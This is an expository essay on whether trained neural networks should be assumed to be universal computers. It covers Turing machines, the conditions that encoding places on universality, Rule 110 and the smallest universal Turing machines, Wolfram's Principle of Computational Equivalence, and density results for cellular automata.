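# Should trained neural networks be assumed to be universal computers?

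## What does it mean to call a system a universal computer?

In the theory of computation, a system is computationally universal, or Turing-complete, if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given a suitable input and enough memory and time. Turing machines are simple imaginary devices that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, and they are still the standard model of what a step-by-step procedure can do. Ordinary programming languages are universal. So are some systems that look nothing like computers, including some very simple rules for updating a row of black and white cells. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has argued from such cases that universality is the norm among systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple. By that argument, the trained neural networks behind today's AI systems are probably universal too, but whether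 it is sound to assume this depends a good deal on what the assumption means.

### Turing machines and the universal machine

A Turing machine has a tape, a head and a finite list of rules. The tape is a row of squares, endless in at least one direction, and each square holds one symbol from a finite set. The head sits over one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. Given the current state and the symbol under the head, the rules determine which symbol the head writes, which way it moves, and which state the machine enters next.

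Turing's first example in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) is a machine that prints 010101 and so on forever. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* needs only two states. In state 1, the machine writes 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2, it writes 1, moves right and returns to state 1.

The symbols on a tape have meaning only by convention. The encyclopedia's next example is an adding machine, which adds only under the convention that a block of n+1 ones stands for the number n. To add 3 and 4, the machine starts with four 1s, a 0 and five 1s. It erases the first 1, replaces the 0 with a 1, then goes back and erases another 1. That leaves eight 1s, which stand for 7.

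Each of these machines does one job. Turing's larger step was to design a single machine that can do the job of any other. A machine's rules are a finite list of short strings, so one can write them on a tape. Turing spelled each state as a D followed by some number of As, and each symbol as a D followed by some number of Cs. The rule "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right and enter state 2" becomes DADDCRDAA. By replacing the letters with digits, he encoded his whole 0101 machine as a 47-digit number.

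The universal machine starts with such a description on its tape. Beyond the description it keeps a running record of the machine it imitates: the contents of that machine's tape, the position of its head, and its state. It takes the current state and symbol from the record, searches the description for the matching rule, marks what that rule requires, and copies out a new record with the change made. Then it starts over. All of this comes down to finding, comparing, marking and copying strings of letters, and Turing showed how to build each of those operations from elementary moves. If $T_i$ is the machine with number $i$, the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) put the defining property of a universal machine $U$ in one line:

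$$U(\langle i, x \rangle) = T_i(x) \quad \text{for every machine } i \text{ and every input } x.$$

The program has become part of the data, much as it does when a laptop loads an app.

### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

Other systems are measured against the Turing machine because of the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can. (The American logician Alonzo Church independently arrived at an equivalent claim.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines such a procedure as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity, and that produces the result in finitely many steps. The usual view is that the thesis can't be proved because it ties an informal idea to a formal one, though a few philosophers and logicians, including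 Saul Kripke, have argued otherwise. Much of the evidence for the thesis comes from mathematicians' proofs that several very different formalisms, including Church's lambda calculus, recursive functions and register machines, all compute exactly the same functions.

So the thesis limits what procedures can compute, though people often take it to claim more. Turing proved that his universal machine can imitate any *Turing* machine, not that it can imitate any machine whatever, as some writers say. The encyclopedia gives an imaginary counterexample to the wider claim: a machine that takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in two moments. Such a machine could compute things that no Turing machine can. This hardly matters for neural networks as people run them now. A network on a digital chip performs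 finite-precision arithmetic that a person could do by hand, given enough time, so the thesis's limit applies to it.

The more serious misreading is that the Church-Turing thesis implies most systems are universal. The thesis sets only an upper limit on what systems can compute, and some systems, such as the 0101 machine, fall far short of it. The claim that universality turns up nearly everywhere is separate and needs its own evidence. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an essay on accidental examples, claims that in any reasonably complex system universality "will almost inevitably pop up unless actively prevented". Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence is more sweeping, holding that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are computations of equivalent sophistication. Someone could accept the Church-Turing thesis and reject both of these claims.

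### Why universality brings undecidable questions

There is no general method for answering some questions about universal systems. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine from a description of a machine and its input whether the machine will ever stop.

Suppose a machine H could always correctly determine whether a given machine halts on a given input. Then one could build a machine D that takes the description of any machine, uses H to determine whether that machine halts when run on its own description, and does the opposite, looping forever if the machine halts and halting if it loops forever. When run on its own description, D would halt if and only if it looped forever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

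The halting problem limits every universal system in the same way. If a row of cells can imitate every Turing machine, then a general method for predicting whether the row will ever show a certain pattern would also solve the halting problem, because any Turing machine could be translated into a row of cells. So no such method exists. Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly every question about what a program computes. Many individual cases are still easy, such as the 0101 machine, which clearly never stops.

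### The conditions hidden in the word

A universal Turing machine works on tape symbols and imitates other Turing machines directly. Any other kind of system needs a translation between its own states and those of a Turing machine. *Turing-Complete vs Turing-Universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes separate names for the two cases. Most authors use the terms interchangeably, but the post is right that the translation needs scrutiny. Whether a system counts as universal depends on its memory, how the program is encoded and how the answer is read off, and a loose standard for any of these makes universality too easy to claim.

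The memory must be able to grow without a limit fixed in advance. It need not be infinite at any given moment, because a Turing machine has only ever used finitely many squares of its tape. But a machine with a tape of fixed, finite length has only finitely many configurations, so it must eventually halt or repeat one, and after a repeat it loops forever. An algorithm can therefore decide whether such a machine halts, which rules out universality, as the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt pointed out in *2,3 Turing machine proof controversy* (2007), a message to a logic mailing list.

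The encoding of the program must not itself do the computing. *Turing-Complete vs Turing-Universal* illustrates this by asking whether the digits of a number such as π are Turing-complete. If the encoding may include any computation at all, one can work out the answer while encoding and then point to a place where it appears in the digits, which contribute nothing to the computation. *Small Universal Petri Nets with Inhibitor Arcs* (2013) therefore requires a fixed encoding that is not too complicated, though theorists are more lenient in practice. For instance, Marvin Minsky's proof that a machine with just two counters is universal encodes the input as an exponentially large number. *Some Considerations on Universality* (2009) asks for simple encodings that are also one-to-one, so that no information is lost. Its example replaces the symbols 0, 1, a and c with 00, 01, 10 and 11, which a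 finite-state device (one with a small fixed memory) can do.

This problem has come up in real proofs. In 2007 Alex Smith offered a proof that a Turing machine with only two states and three symbols is universal. His construction started from a tape with an infinite, non-repeating pattern, which a separate process had to write. Todd Rowland defended the proof, arguing that this process was computationally weak and played no part once the machine was running. Pratt replied in *Simple Turing machines, Universality, Encodings, etc* (2007) that an encoding which also determines how long each pass runs is not weak enough, because accepting it would let one "prove" that a machine with bounded memory is universal.

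Pratt also showed that a helper too weak to be universal can still make a combined system universal. A pushdown automaton stores its data in a single stack and can reach only the top item. Two of them together are universal, though one alone is not, because one stack can hold the tape to the left of a Turing machine's head and the other the tape to the right. In the example from *Simplest universal Turing machine* (2007), one automaton is the machine under test and the other is the judge that inspects its behaviour and outputs the answer. Pratt suggested capping the judge's resources at an amount computable from the length of the input.

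The method of reading off the answer must also be simple. When a Turing machine stops, the result is on its tape, but many systems never stop. Rule 110, a simple cell-updating rule that turned out to be universal, updates its row of cells forever, so somebody has to decide which pattern counts as "finished". *Decidability and Universality in Symbolic Dynamical Systems*, by Delvenne, Kůrka and Blondel, defines universality using a finite automaton that monitors the system. The system counts as universal if some question about what the monitor could register is as hard as the halting problem. The paper also reports that researchers have no agreed definition of universality for cellular automata, the family that Rule 110 belongs to.

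### Neural networks in the same terms

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, using many examples, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The formula is divided into layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using its weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, also has an attention step in each layer, which lets the calculation at one position in a text use information from other positions.

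Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. One run of the input through all the layers is a forward pass, and in a language model it yields a probability for every possible next token. To get more than one token, the software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the input and runs another pass. This is autoregressive decoding. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, write the probability of a whole continuation as a product of single steps:

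$$p(s_{n+1} \ldots s_{n+k} \mid s_1 \ldots s_n) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} p(s_{n+j} \mid s_1 \ldots s_{n+j-1}).$$

Decoding normally stops when the model produces a special stop token or the text fills the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can read at once. A forward pass goes through the same number of layers however hard the question is. Theorists describe its power with circuit classes, which are families of problems that circuits of limited size and depth can solve. Decoding can repeat the pass many times, using the growing text as a kind of memory, so a result about one pass need not hold for the whole process.

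### The objection that every real machine is finite

No physical machine is strictly universal, because none has unlimited memory. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens has 100,000 to the power 1,000,000, or 10 to the power 5,000,000, distinct full windows. If the software always picks the most likely token, each window determines the next, so the model can only move among these states. Schuurmans (2023) observed in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic model that reads strings of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton.

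With random sampling, the model becomes a finite Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of possible moves at about $10^{9{,}632}$ for GPT-3, a 2020 model with a far smaller window. GPT-3's training text contained about $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens. Most of the states are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful states as $T b^{K-1}$, where $T$ is the vocabulary size, $K$ the window length and $b$ the number of words that can sensibly come next. Even if $b$ were only 10, the million-token window would have about $10^{1{,}000{,}004}$ meaningful states.

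A language model is therefore formally a finite automaton, but so is a laptop. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory has roughly 10 to the power 40 billion configurations, and nobody programs one by thinking about its state diagram. If anything, the model is more limited than the laptop. A full window of a million tokens holds about 17 million bits, or two megabytes, and ordinary decoding only adds tokens, so the model cannot erase one and reuse the space.

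The finite-state description leaves out the split between a short fixed rule and the memory it works on. A sorting program is the same program whether the list has ten entries or ten million. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing's definition assumes endless tape and time so that a function does not count as uncomputable merely because some machine ran out of room. When Noosphere89 (2025), in *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?*, defended applying the term to finite computers, one commenter answered, "You can, but you'll be wrong." The commenter is right about a single device with fixed memory, but it is more useful to ask what happens if one adds memory and leaves the rule alone. On a laptop, the same programs can then solve larger problems, at least until they run out of addresses. The answer is less clear for a transformer, because a longer window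 includes positions that the weights never handled in training, and the rule is not guaranteed to keep working there.

The idealisation is also useful where the bound is too large to matter. In principle, one can determine whether a finite machine halts by running it until it stops or repeats a state, but this is impractical for a machine with 10 to the power 5,000,000 states. The idealisation is misleading when the question is about resources, because a proof of universality doesn't establish how many tokens a model will need for a particular problem or whether they will fit in its context window.

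### Universal approximation is something else

Writing on neural networks also uses "universal" in a second sense, which is easy to confuse with the first. The universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko proved in 1989, is about networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output. Take any continuous function $f$ of $m$ numbers between 0 and 1, and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$. Then some choice of size and weights makes the network

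$$F(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, \sigma\Big(\sum_j W_{ij} x_j + \beta_i\Big)$$

stay within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$ everywhere. Here $\sigma$ is a fixed S-shaped function and each term of the outer sum is one hidden unit.

The lecture slides *Architectures and Universality* (McAllester, 2017) call this theorem irrelevant because of the size of the networks involved. A network can compute any yes-or-no function of $m$ bits by giving each "yes" input its own hidden unit that recognises it, but this is a lookup table, and its length typically grows exponentially with $m$. One example is parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. Half of all strings do, so the lookup network for 100-bit strings needs about 6 × 10²⁹ hidden units, and it can't handle strings of 101 bits. Cleverer networks need far fewer units, but each still has a fixed input size. A Turing machine can compute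 parity for strings of any length with two working states, switching between them at every 1.

Approximation theorems provide a separate network for each function, tolerance and input size. A universal computer is one fixed system that does different jobs when given different programs as input. A family of networks can therefore approximate every continuous function even if no network in it is a universal computer.

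### Three claims about neural networks

"Neural networks are universal computers" can still mean several things. One is that some setting of the weights makes a given architecture universal, where an architecture is the layout of a network before anyone has fixed its weights. This is a claim about expressivity, or what an architecture can compute under some setting of its weights, whether or not training would find that setting. A theorist can prove it by writing out suitable weights by hand. The result is about as informative as learning that the programming language C++ can express any program. McAllester uses C++ as an example of a universal architecture, and notes that a theorem about how well a concise program will do on new data doesn't help anyone find such a program.

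The claim may instead be that one particular model, with the weights it already has, simulates a universal machine under some encoding of the program and its input. Lewandowski and colleagues distinguish their work from earlier results, which covered what a class of models can represent or learn and left open what any given model can do. A universal machine has finitely many rules, so the proof mostly consists of checking that the model carries out each one correctly and that the steps chain together over a memory that can grow. The result also depends heavily on the conditions placed on the encoding. When Schuurmans connected a language model to an outside memory, he restricted the code between them to finite-state text matching, so that the universality could not come from the code. Lewandowski and colleagues require a one-to-one codebook, a fixed translation between the simulated machine's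 symbols and the model's inputs. Even with these restrictions, the inputs need not resemble anything a user would type.

Most people probably have in mind the claim that training produces universal behaviour on ordinary inputs. Someone describes a procedure in plain language and supplies the data, and the model carries the procedure out correctly, on long inputs as well as short ones. This claim depends on learnability, meaning what a training procedure will find from finite data. It is much harder to establish, because ordinary requests do not come as a finite table that one can check line by line. The existence of a universal learner does not settle it either. Leonid Levin described a search that runs all programs side by side and gives each program of $\ell$ bits a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the time. When answers can be checked, this search is at most a constant factor slower than any other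 method of finding them, but the constant is about 10³⁰ for a program of just 100 bits.

A model that behaved universally on ordinary inputs would be universal under at least one encoding, plain language, and its weights would show that its architecture can be universal. The reverse inferences do not hold. A universal machine prints 0101 forever if its tape holds the description of the 0101 machine, and a model that simulates a universal machine under some contrived code may still get a long multiplication wrong when asked in English.

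## Which simple programs have turned out to be universal?

Some very small programs are universal, including a cell-updating rule that fits in one sentence and Turing machines with a few states. But programs this small usually need an elaborate input to carry out a particular computation, and much of the disagreement is about how elaborate an input to allow.

### Rule 110

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, each according to its own state and the states of its neighbours. In an elementary cellular automaton the grid is a single row, each cell is 0 or 1, and only the cell itself and the two cells beside it matter. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns a new value to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ elementary rules. This is Rule 110:

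| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The name comes from the bottom row, since 01101110 is 110 in binary. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, states the rule in words: a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Starting from a single 1 in a row of 0s, the first six steps are:

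```
      1
     11
    111
   1101
  11111
 110001
1110011
```

The first two steps only add a 1 on the left. In the third step the middle 1 of 111 has a 1 on either side, so it turns into 0.

In longer runs of Rule 110, small patterns called gliders move through a regular background and change or destroy each other when they collide. The computer scientists Neary and Woods show in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) that the background used in the universality proof, the "ether", repeats every 14 cells and every seven steps. Wolfram suspected by 1985 that Rule 110 was universal, and he later gave the problem to a young assistant, Matthew Cook. According to Wolfram Science, the website of Wolfram's book, Cook became increasingly convinced after a few months that nobody would ever prove it. Wolfram insisted that he keep trying, and the breakthrough came in 1994. The full proof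 is in Cook's *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004).

Cook made Rule 110 imitate a Turing machine indirectly, through a device called a cyclic tag system, which has a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of shorter strings. At each step it deletes the first symbol of its string. If that symbol was 1, it adds the current item of the list to the end; if it was 0, it adds nothing. Either way it moves on to the next item, returning to the top after the last one. *Computability and Tiling Problems* (2023) gives an example with the list 101, 110, 10 and the starting string 11. The string becomes 1101, then 101110, then 0111010. The first symbol is now 0, so the system deletes it and adds nothing, which leaves 111010. Cyclic tag systems are universal because one can translate any Turing machine into an older kind of tag system and translate that into a cyclic one.

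In Cook's construction, gliders in the middle of the row represent the main string. The list, repeated forever, comes in from the right as a stream of gliders. When the front of the next item hits the first symbol of the string, the collision removes the symbol. If the symbol was a 1, the item passes through the rest of the string to its far end. If it was a 0, the collision produces a pattern that erases the item. Another endless stream of gliders, the "ossifiers", arrives from the left and fixes each new item in place at the end of the string.

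The timing has to be exact, so Cook spaces the ossifiers widely enough that none hits the stored string by mistake, and makes the length of every list item a multiple of six to line up the collisions. To signal that the computation has finished, Cook arranges for the sequence 01101001101000 to appear if and only if the simulated Turing machine halts.

The proof that Rule 110 is universal needs an infinite, carefully built pattern on each side of the input. These patterns only repeat and are the same for every input, so they can't contain an answer worked out in advance. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) checked the rest of the encoding by tracing the whole chain of translations from a Turing machine to Rule 110 and back. They found that encoding and decoding take only polynomial time and an amount of memory proportional to the size of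 the input. A universal machine can run computations that take far longer than polynomial time, so this is good evidence that Rule 110, rather than the encoding, does the computing.

The original construction was also exponentially slow. A tag system has no easy way to tell which symbols are next to each other, so early translations stored a number as a long run of identical symbols. Neary and Woods found a way around this that reduced the slowdown to polynomial. As Neary and Woods (2011) explain in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, this implies that predicting $t$ steps of Rule 110 is P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If a widely held conjecture is true, even a very large parallel computer can't skip quickly to the result.

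### The Game of Life

John Conway's Game of Life works on a two-dimensional grid, where each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The Game of Life also has gliders. Streams of gliders can serve as signals, and their collisions can serve as logic gates. *A Computation in a Cellular Automaton Collider Rule 110* (2016) dates Conway's universal design to 1982. Conway's design can start from a finite pattern on an empty grid, unlike Cook's construction.

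In *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, the cognitive scientist Harry Foundalis mentions a working Turing machine that Paul Rendell built in the Game of Life in 2000. Foundalis adds that flipping a single cell in a design like this usually ruins it.

The Game of Life is also intrinsically universal, which means that it can simulate every other cellular automaton directly, with blocks of its cells standing for single cells of the other. This property is stronger than Turing-completeness. Cotler and colleagues point out that some reversible automata, which run equally well backwards, contain universal Turing machines, but no reversible automaton can simulate an irreversible one in this way. They also prove that every intrinsically universal automaton supports self-replicating patterns, and they list as unknown whether Rule 110 does. So in 2025 it was also unknown whether Rule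 110 is intrinsically universal.

### The smallest universal Turing machines

In 1956 the mathematician Claude Shannon asked how small a universal Turing machine could be, counting states and symbols. Marvin Minsky and Shigeru Watanabe then competed to find the smallest, and in 1962 Minsky produced one with seven states and four symbols. The records since then depend on what the machine finds on its tape at the start:

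| Tape on either side of the input | Small universal machines (states, symbols) | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | (15, 2), (5, 5) | Neary and Woods |
| Repeating pattern on one side | (4, 5) | Neary and Woods |
| Repeating patterns on both sides | (6, 2), (3, 3), (2, 4) | Neary and Woods |
| Non-repeating pattern | (2, 3) | Alex Smith |

Normally, the tape must be blank outside the input. Theorists call a machine weakly universal if it instead needs a fixed pattern that repeats forever on both sides of the input, and semi-weakly universal if it needs one on only one side. A machine with such a pattern needs fewer states. A universal machine usually marks parts of its stored program as it reads them and must later remove the marks, but if the program repeats forever along the tape, the machine can use a fresh copy instead.

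The weakly universal machines in the table simulate Rule 110. They sweep back and forth over a widening stretch of tape, and each full sweep computes one more step of the rule. For six of the eight combinations of a cell and its two neighbours, the cell and its right neighbour are enough to determine the new value. The left neighbour matters only when the cell and its right neighbour are both 1. In that case the machine writes the value that would be right if the left neighbour were also 1, and goes back to correct it if that neighbour is 0.

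Wolfram and Cook had argued that a Turing machine with two states and five symbols is universal because it simulates Rule 110. Hughes (2012), in *Is Wolfram and Cook's (2,5) Turing machine really universal?*, found a gap in the argument. Wolfram had described the simulation for rows that are all 0s outside the input, but Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal needs non-blank patterns that go on forever. A finite number of copies of these patterns isn't enough, because the halting problem rules out a general method for calculating in advance how many a computation will need. Hughes closed the gap by constructing repeating tape patterns that let the machine simulate Rule 110 with the infinite patterns Cook's proof needs.

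There are also lower limits on the size of a universal machine. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), judged all 4,096 machines with two states and two symbols too simple to be universal. Liudmila Pavlotskaya proved that no machine with three states and two symbols is universal if one of its rules is reserved for halting. She claimed the same for two states and three symbols but did not publish a proof.

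Alex Smith won a prize from Wolfram in 2007 for his proof about a machine of that last size. The two results don't conflict, because Smith's machine never halts. Wolfram Science outlines his proof in two stages. The first uses a chain of intermediate systems to show that the machine can carry out any fixed number of steps of any cyclic tag system. The second extends this to unlimited runs by placing one setup after another on a single tape, each with room for a longer run of the same computation. If one run is too short to reach the answer, the machine moves on to the next. The setups keep growing, so the pattern on the tape never repeats.

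Pratt's objection about machines with bounded memory assumed that someone restarts the machine on longer and longer inputs. Smith replied that nobody restarts his machine, which runs on one tape from start to finish. Pratt accepted that this was less objectionable, but asked whether a simple non-repeating tape could still supply computing power that the machine lacks.

Pratt found machines that are universal only when the tape has a non-repeating pattern. They have two heads that can read but not write, and the heads must move in opposite directions whenever both are on white squares. No machine of this kind is universal on a repeating tape, but some are if the squares at positions 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on are black, because the growing gaps let the machine keep a second counter. Repeating patterns are less of a problem, because a machine with enough extra states can produce the repetition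 itself.

Pratt's example shows that Smith's tape may do the essential computation, but it doesn't prove that it does. Smith's proof was published in *Complex Systems* as *Universality of Wolfram's 2, 3 Turing Machine* (2020), and Calude (2011) lists the result among weak forms of universality. Calling the machine universal is reasonable as long as one mentions the tape, but comparing it directly with the 15-state machine would be misleading.

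The search for the smallest universal machine has taught theorists less than some of them hoped. Aaronson, in *The Aaronson $25.00 Prize*, cites the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who thought in the 1950s that such a machine would reveal something about the nature of computation and was later disappointed.

### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram's Principle is a series of claims, each stronger than the one before. The weakest is that there is a highest level of computation, which universal systems reach and nothing exceeds. This claim rests mostly on the evidence for the Church-Turing thesis, plus an assumption about physics. Wolfram argues that if the fundamental laws of physics are a program that a universal system can emulate, then no process in the universe can exceed such a system's computational abilities. It is not known whether the laws are like that, but the answer makes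 little difference to programs that people run on ordinary computers.

The next claim is that among systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple, an overwhelming fraction are universal. In 2002, Wolfram counted "rule 110 and three others like it" as proven universal among the 256 elementary rules. The three others are Rule 110 with left and right swapped, with 0 and 1 swapped, and with both swaps, so all four rest on one proof. Merging all such variants reduces the 256 rules to 88, and Wolfram's list contains one of them. He also found universal rules in nearly every kind of system he considered, but as he points out, this shows only that such rules exist, not that they are typical. Theorems about how common universal rules are in a large family, known as density theorems, would be more direct evidence.

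The shortage of proofs isn't strong evidence against Wolfram either. Proving Rule 110 universal took years, and there is no general test for universality. The computer scientist Klaus Sutner reports in *CA and Intermediate Degrees* (2004) that even a device that solved the halting problem could not decide in every case whether a cellular automaton is universal. Wolfram expects most attempts to classify a rule to end without a verdict, and the Principle implies that nearly all of those undecided rules are universal. A single proof about Rule 110 gives that prediction only modest support. Wolfram's main unproved example was Rule 30, whose patterns look random, and he anticipated the objection that it might be too random for anyone to harness for computation.

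Even if most complicated rules are universal, the rules people meet in practice might be exceptions, as Wolfram recognises. He notes that engineers tend to choose rules whose behaviour they can predict, and that natural selection seems to favour such rules too. He guesses that rules not selected in this way resemble random ones.

A universal rule can carry out any computation from a suitable start. Wolfram's strongest claim is that even from a very simple start, behaviour that isn't obviously simple will almost always amount to an equally sophisticated computation. He concedes that the Rule 110 proof does not support this, because it used extremely complicated starting conditions for even rather simple computations. His evidence is mostly pictures in which a simple start leads to great complexity. He suggests that such a pattern may eventually contain essentially every possible block of cells,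 and so work as a directory of all computations.

Foundalis objects that the long, special block needed for a given computation will practically never turn up by chance. He acknowledges that this is a probabilistic argument, not a proof. But with Wolfram's directory, as with the digits of π, finding the right block may also take as much work as the computation itself.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related criticism in his *Book Review on A New Kind of Science* (2002). All the tiny universal machines known then needed their programs to be encoded in an extremely complicated way. Aaronson thought the real question was whether a very short program could solve a problem of interest, such as multiplying matrices, with the data in a standard format. Wolfram's book gave no example. If no such programs exist, Aaronson argued, then restricting attention to tiny programs only replaces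 a hopeless search for programs with a hopeless search for encodings. He also saw the Principle as close to conventional wisdom in computer science, so he objected mainly that it added little. His observation that the known simulations were exponentially slow is now out of date.

### Does complicated behaviour imply universality?

Under the Principle, how a system's behaviour looks is a guide to its computing power. Wolfram had earlier sorted cellular automata into four classes by how they evolve from random starts. Class 1 automata become uniform, class 2 automata repeat, class 3 automata look chaotic, and class 4 automata, such as Rule 110, produce long-lived moving structures that interact. He conjectured that class 4 rules are universal.

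Dhar, Lakdawala and colleagues, in *Universal Cellular Automata and Class 4*, tested how well a cellular automaton's class predicts whether it is universal. They built automata around Minsky's seven-state, four-symbol machine. Each cell holds either one of the four tape symbols or one of the seven head states marked left or right, which makes 4 + 14 = 18 possible values. Minsky's machine has only one head, so it determines only the rule table entries for neighborhoods with at most one head. The researchers could fill in the other entries however they liked, and every choice gave a universal automaton. Yet from random starts, which nearly always contain many heads, some of these automata looked like class 2, some like class 3 and some like class 4.

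So a universal rule can look repetitive on almost every input. This doesn't contradict the Principle, which is an inference in the other direction, from complicated behaviour to universality. But it weakens the case for judging a rule by its appearance, because the typical pictures come from almost entirely different inputs than the ones on which the automaton computes.

Sutner has constructed systems that are complicated but not universal, which are counterexamples to Wolfram's own inference. They rely on the fact that undecidable problems are not all equally hard. In the 1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved that some are easier than the halting problem, in the sense that even a device that answered every question of the easier kind could not solve the halting problem. *Computational Processes and Incompleteness* (Sutner 2009) describes a theorem that extends this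 result to cellular automata. It concerns the question of whether one given arrangement of cells will ever lead to another. For every level of difficulty from decidable up to the halting problem, including the intermediate ones, there is a one-dimensional automaton for which this question has exactly that difficulty.

When predicting an automaton is a problem of intermediate difficulty, no general method can predict what the automaton will do. But the automaton isn't universal in the usual sense, because predicting a universal automaton is as hard as the halting problem.

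Exceptions like these don't refute the Principle, because the words "almost all" allow for them. Wolfram also says that in the known examples, only the part of the behaviour chosen as the output is too restricted for universality, while almost everything else in the system is universal. Wolfram Science's *Intermediate degrees* illustrates this with Friedberg and Muchnik's construction, which works through a list of all possible programs and therefore has universal components.

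Sutner found some support for this reply. He defined a process as a very simple updating device with a fixed starting arrangement, watched by an observer with limited memory. He then showed that the simplest standard construction of an intermediate problem does not give an intermediate process. The construction has to compute a second set of numbers, and an observer who watches both sets can extract information as hard to compute as the halting problem. Sutner did not rule out other kinds of construction.

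Nobody had found a natural example either. Sutner quotes the logician Martin Davis, who observed that no problem mathematicians had already studied and named had turned out to be intermediate. *On the necessity of complexity* (2012) likewise calls the processes that generate intermediate problems very artificial and unlikely to occur in nature. This is probably the best evidence for Wolfram's view that there is little between simple and universal. Still, it comes from the problems mathematicians have happened to study. In 2004 Sutner suggested, as "a wild speculation", that Rule 30 might be intermediate.

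It is hard to say what would count against the Principle, because "almost all" has no definite meaning without a way of counting systems, and "obviously simple" has no agreed definition. Wolfram even expects that most statements that can be proved by ordinary mathematical methods will be largely irrelevant to the true Principle. As Pratt noted during the dispute over Smith's machine, the Principle gets weaker as the definition of universality gets looser, and it is trivially true if every machine counts as universal.

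## What fraction of simple programs is universal?

Some simple programs, such as Rule 110, are universal. To measure how common they are, one has to work out what fraction of all the programs in some family is universal. Mathematicians have done this for several families, with very different results.

### Counting rules

The rule table for a cellular automaton with $n$ states and a neighbourhood of three cells has $n^3$ entries, so there are $n^{n^3}$ possible rules. Two states give the 256 elementary rules, and three give about 7.6 trillion. Nobody can classify that many rules one at a time, so theorists study how the share of universal rules changes as the rule tables get larger.

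In 2005 Theyssier, in *How Common Can Be Universality for Cellular Automata?*, fixed the neighbourhood and let the number of states grow. If $A_n$ is the set of rules with $n$ states, the density of a property $P$ is

$$\mu(P) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{|A_n \cap P|}{|A_n|},$$

provided the limit exists. "Almost all" means a density of 1, so that the share gets as close to 100% as one likes once $n$ is large enough. There can still be infinitely many exceptions, and a density implies nothing about any particular $n$, including the 256 elementary rules.

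Theyssier counted rules that are intrinsically universal, meaning they can directly simulate every other cellular automaton. This property is stronger than Turing-completeness, so if almost all rules in a family are intrinsically universal, almost all are also Turing-complete. But even if few rules were intrinsically universal, many could still be Turing-complete.

### Why almost all captive automata are universal

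In a captive automaton, a cell may only take a state that is already present in its neighbourhood. If the three cells in the neighbourhood are red, red and blue, the new cell can be red or blue but not green. For an elementary rule, this only means that 000 must give 0 and 111 must give 1, which is true of 64 of the 256 rules. Rule 110 isn't among them, because it turns 111 into 0. With more states the restriction is severe, since each table entry in a 100-state automaton with three-cell neighbourhoods has at most three options instead of 100.

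A row of red and blue cells will therefore stay red and blue forever. The same is true of any subset of the states, so each subset forms a smaller automaton governed by its own part of the table. A 100-state captive automaton contains 4,950 two-state automata, one for each pair of states.

In Theyssier's proof, each of these smaller automata is a separate chance to get a universal one. Let $B$ be a captive automaton known to be intrinsically universal. Suppose we pick a captive rule at random from those with far more states than $B$, and divide its states into $k$ separate blocks, each with as many states as $B$. Within one block, the rule is a random captive rule on that many states, so it is a copy of $B$ with a fixed probability $p > 0$. This probability does not depend on the size of the whole automaton, because the rule's entries inside a block can't take states from outside it.

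Separate blocks use separate entries of the table, so their outcomes are independent, and the probability that all $k$ blocks miss is

$$(1-p)^k.$$

The probability that no block contains a copy of $B$ goes to zero as the number of states, and with it the number of blocks $k$, grows. One copy is enough to make the automaton universal, because when started with only the states in that block, it behaves exactly like $B$. If each block had a probability $p = 0.001$ of containing a copy and there were 5,000 blocks, the probability that none did would be $0.999^{5000}$, or about 0.7%, so more than 99% of the rules would be universal.

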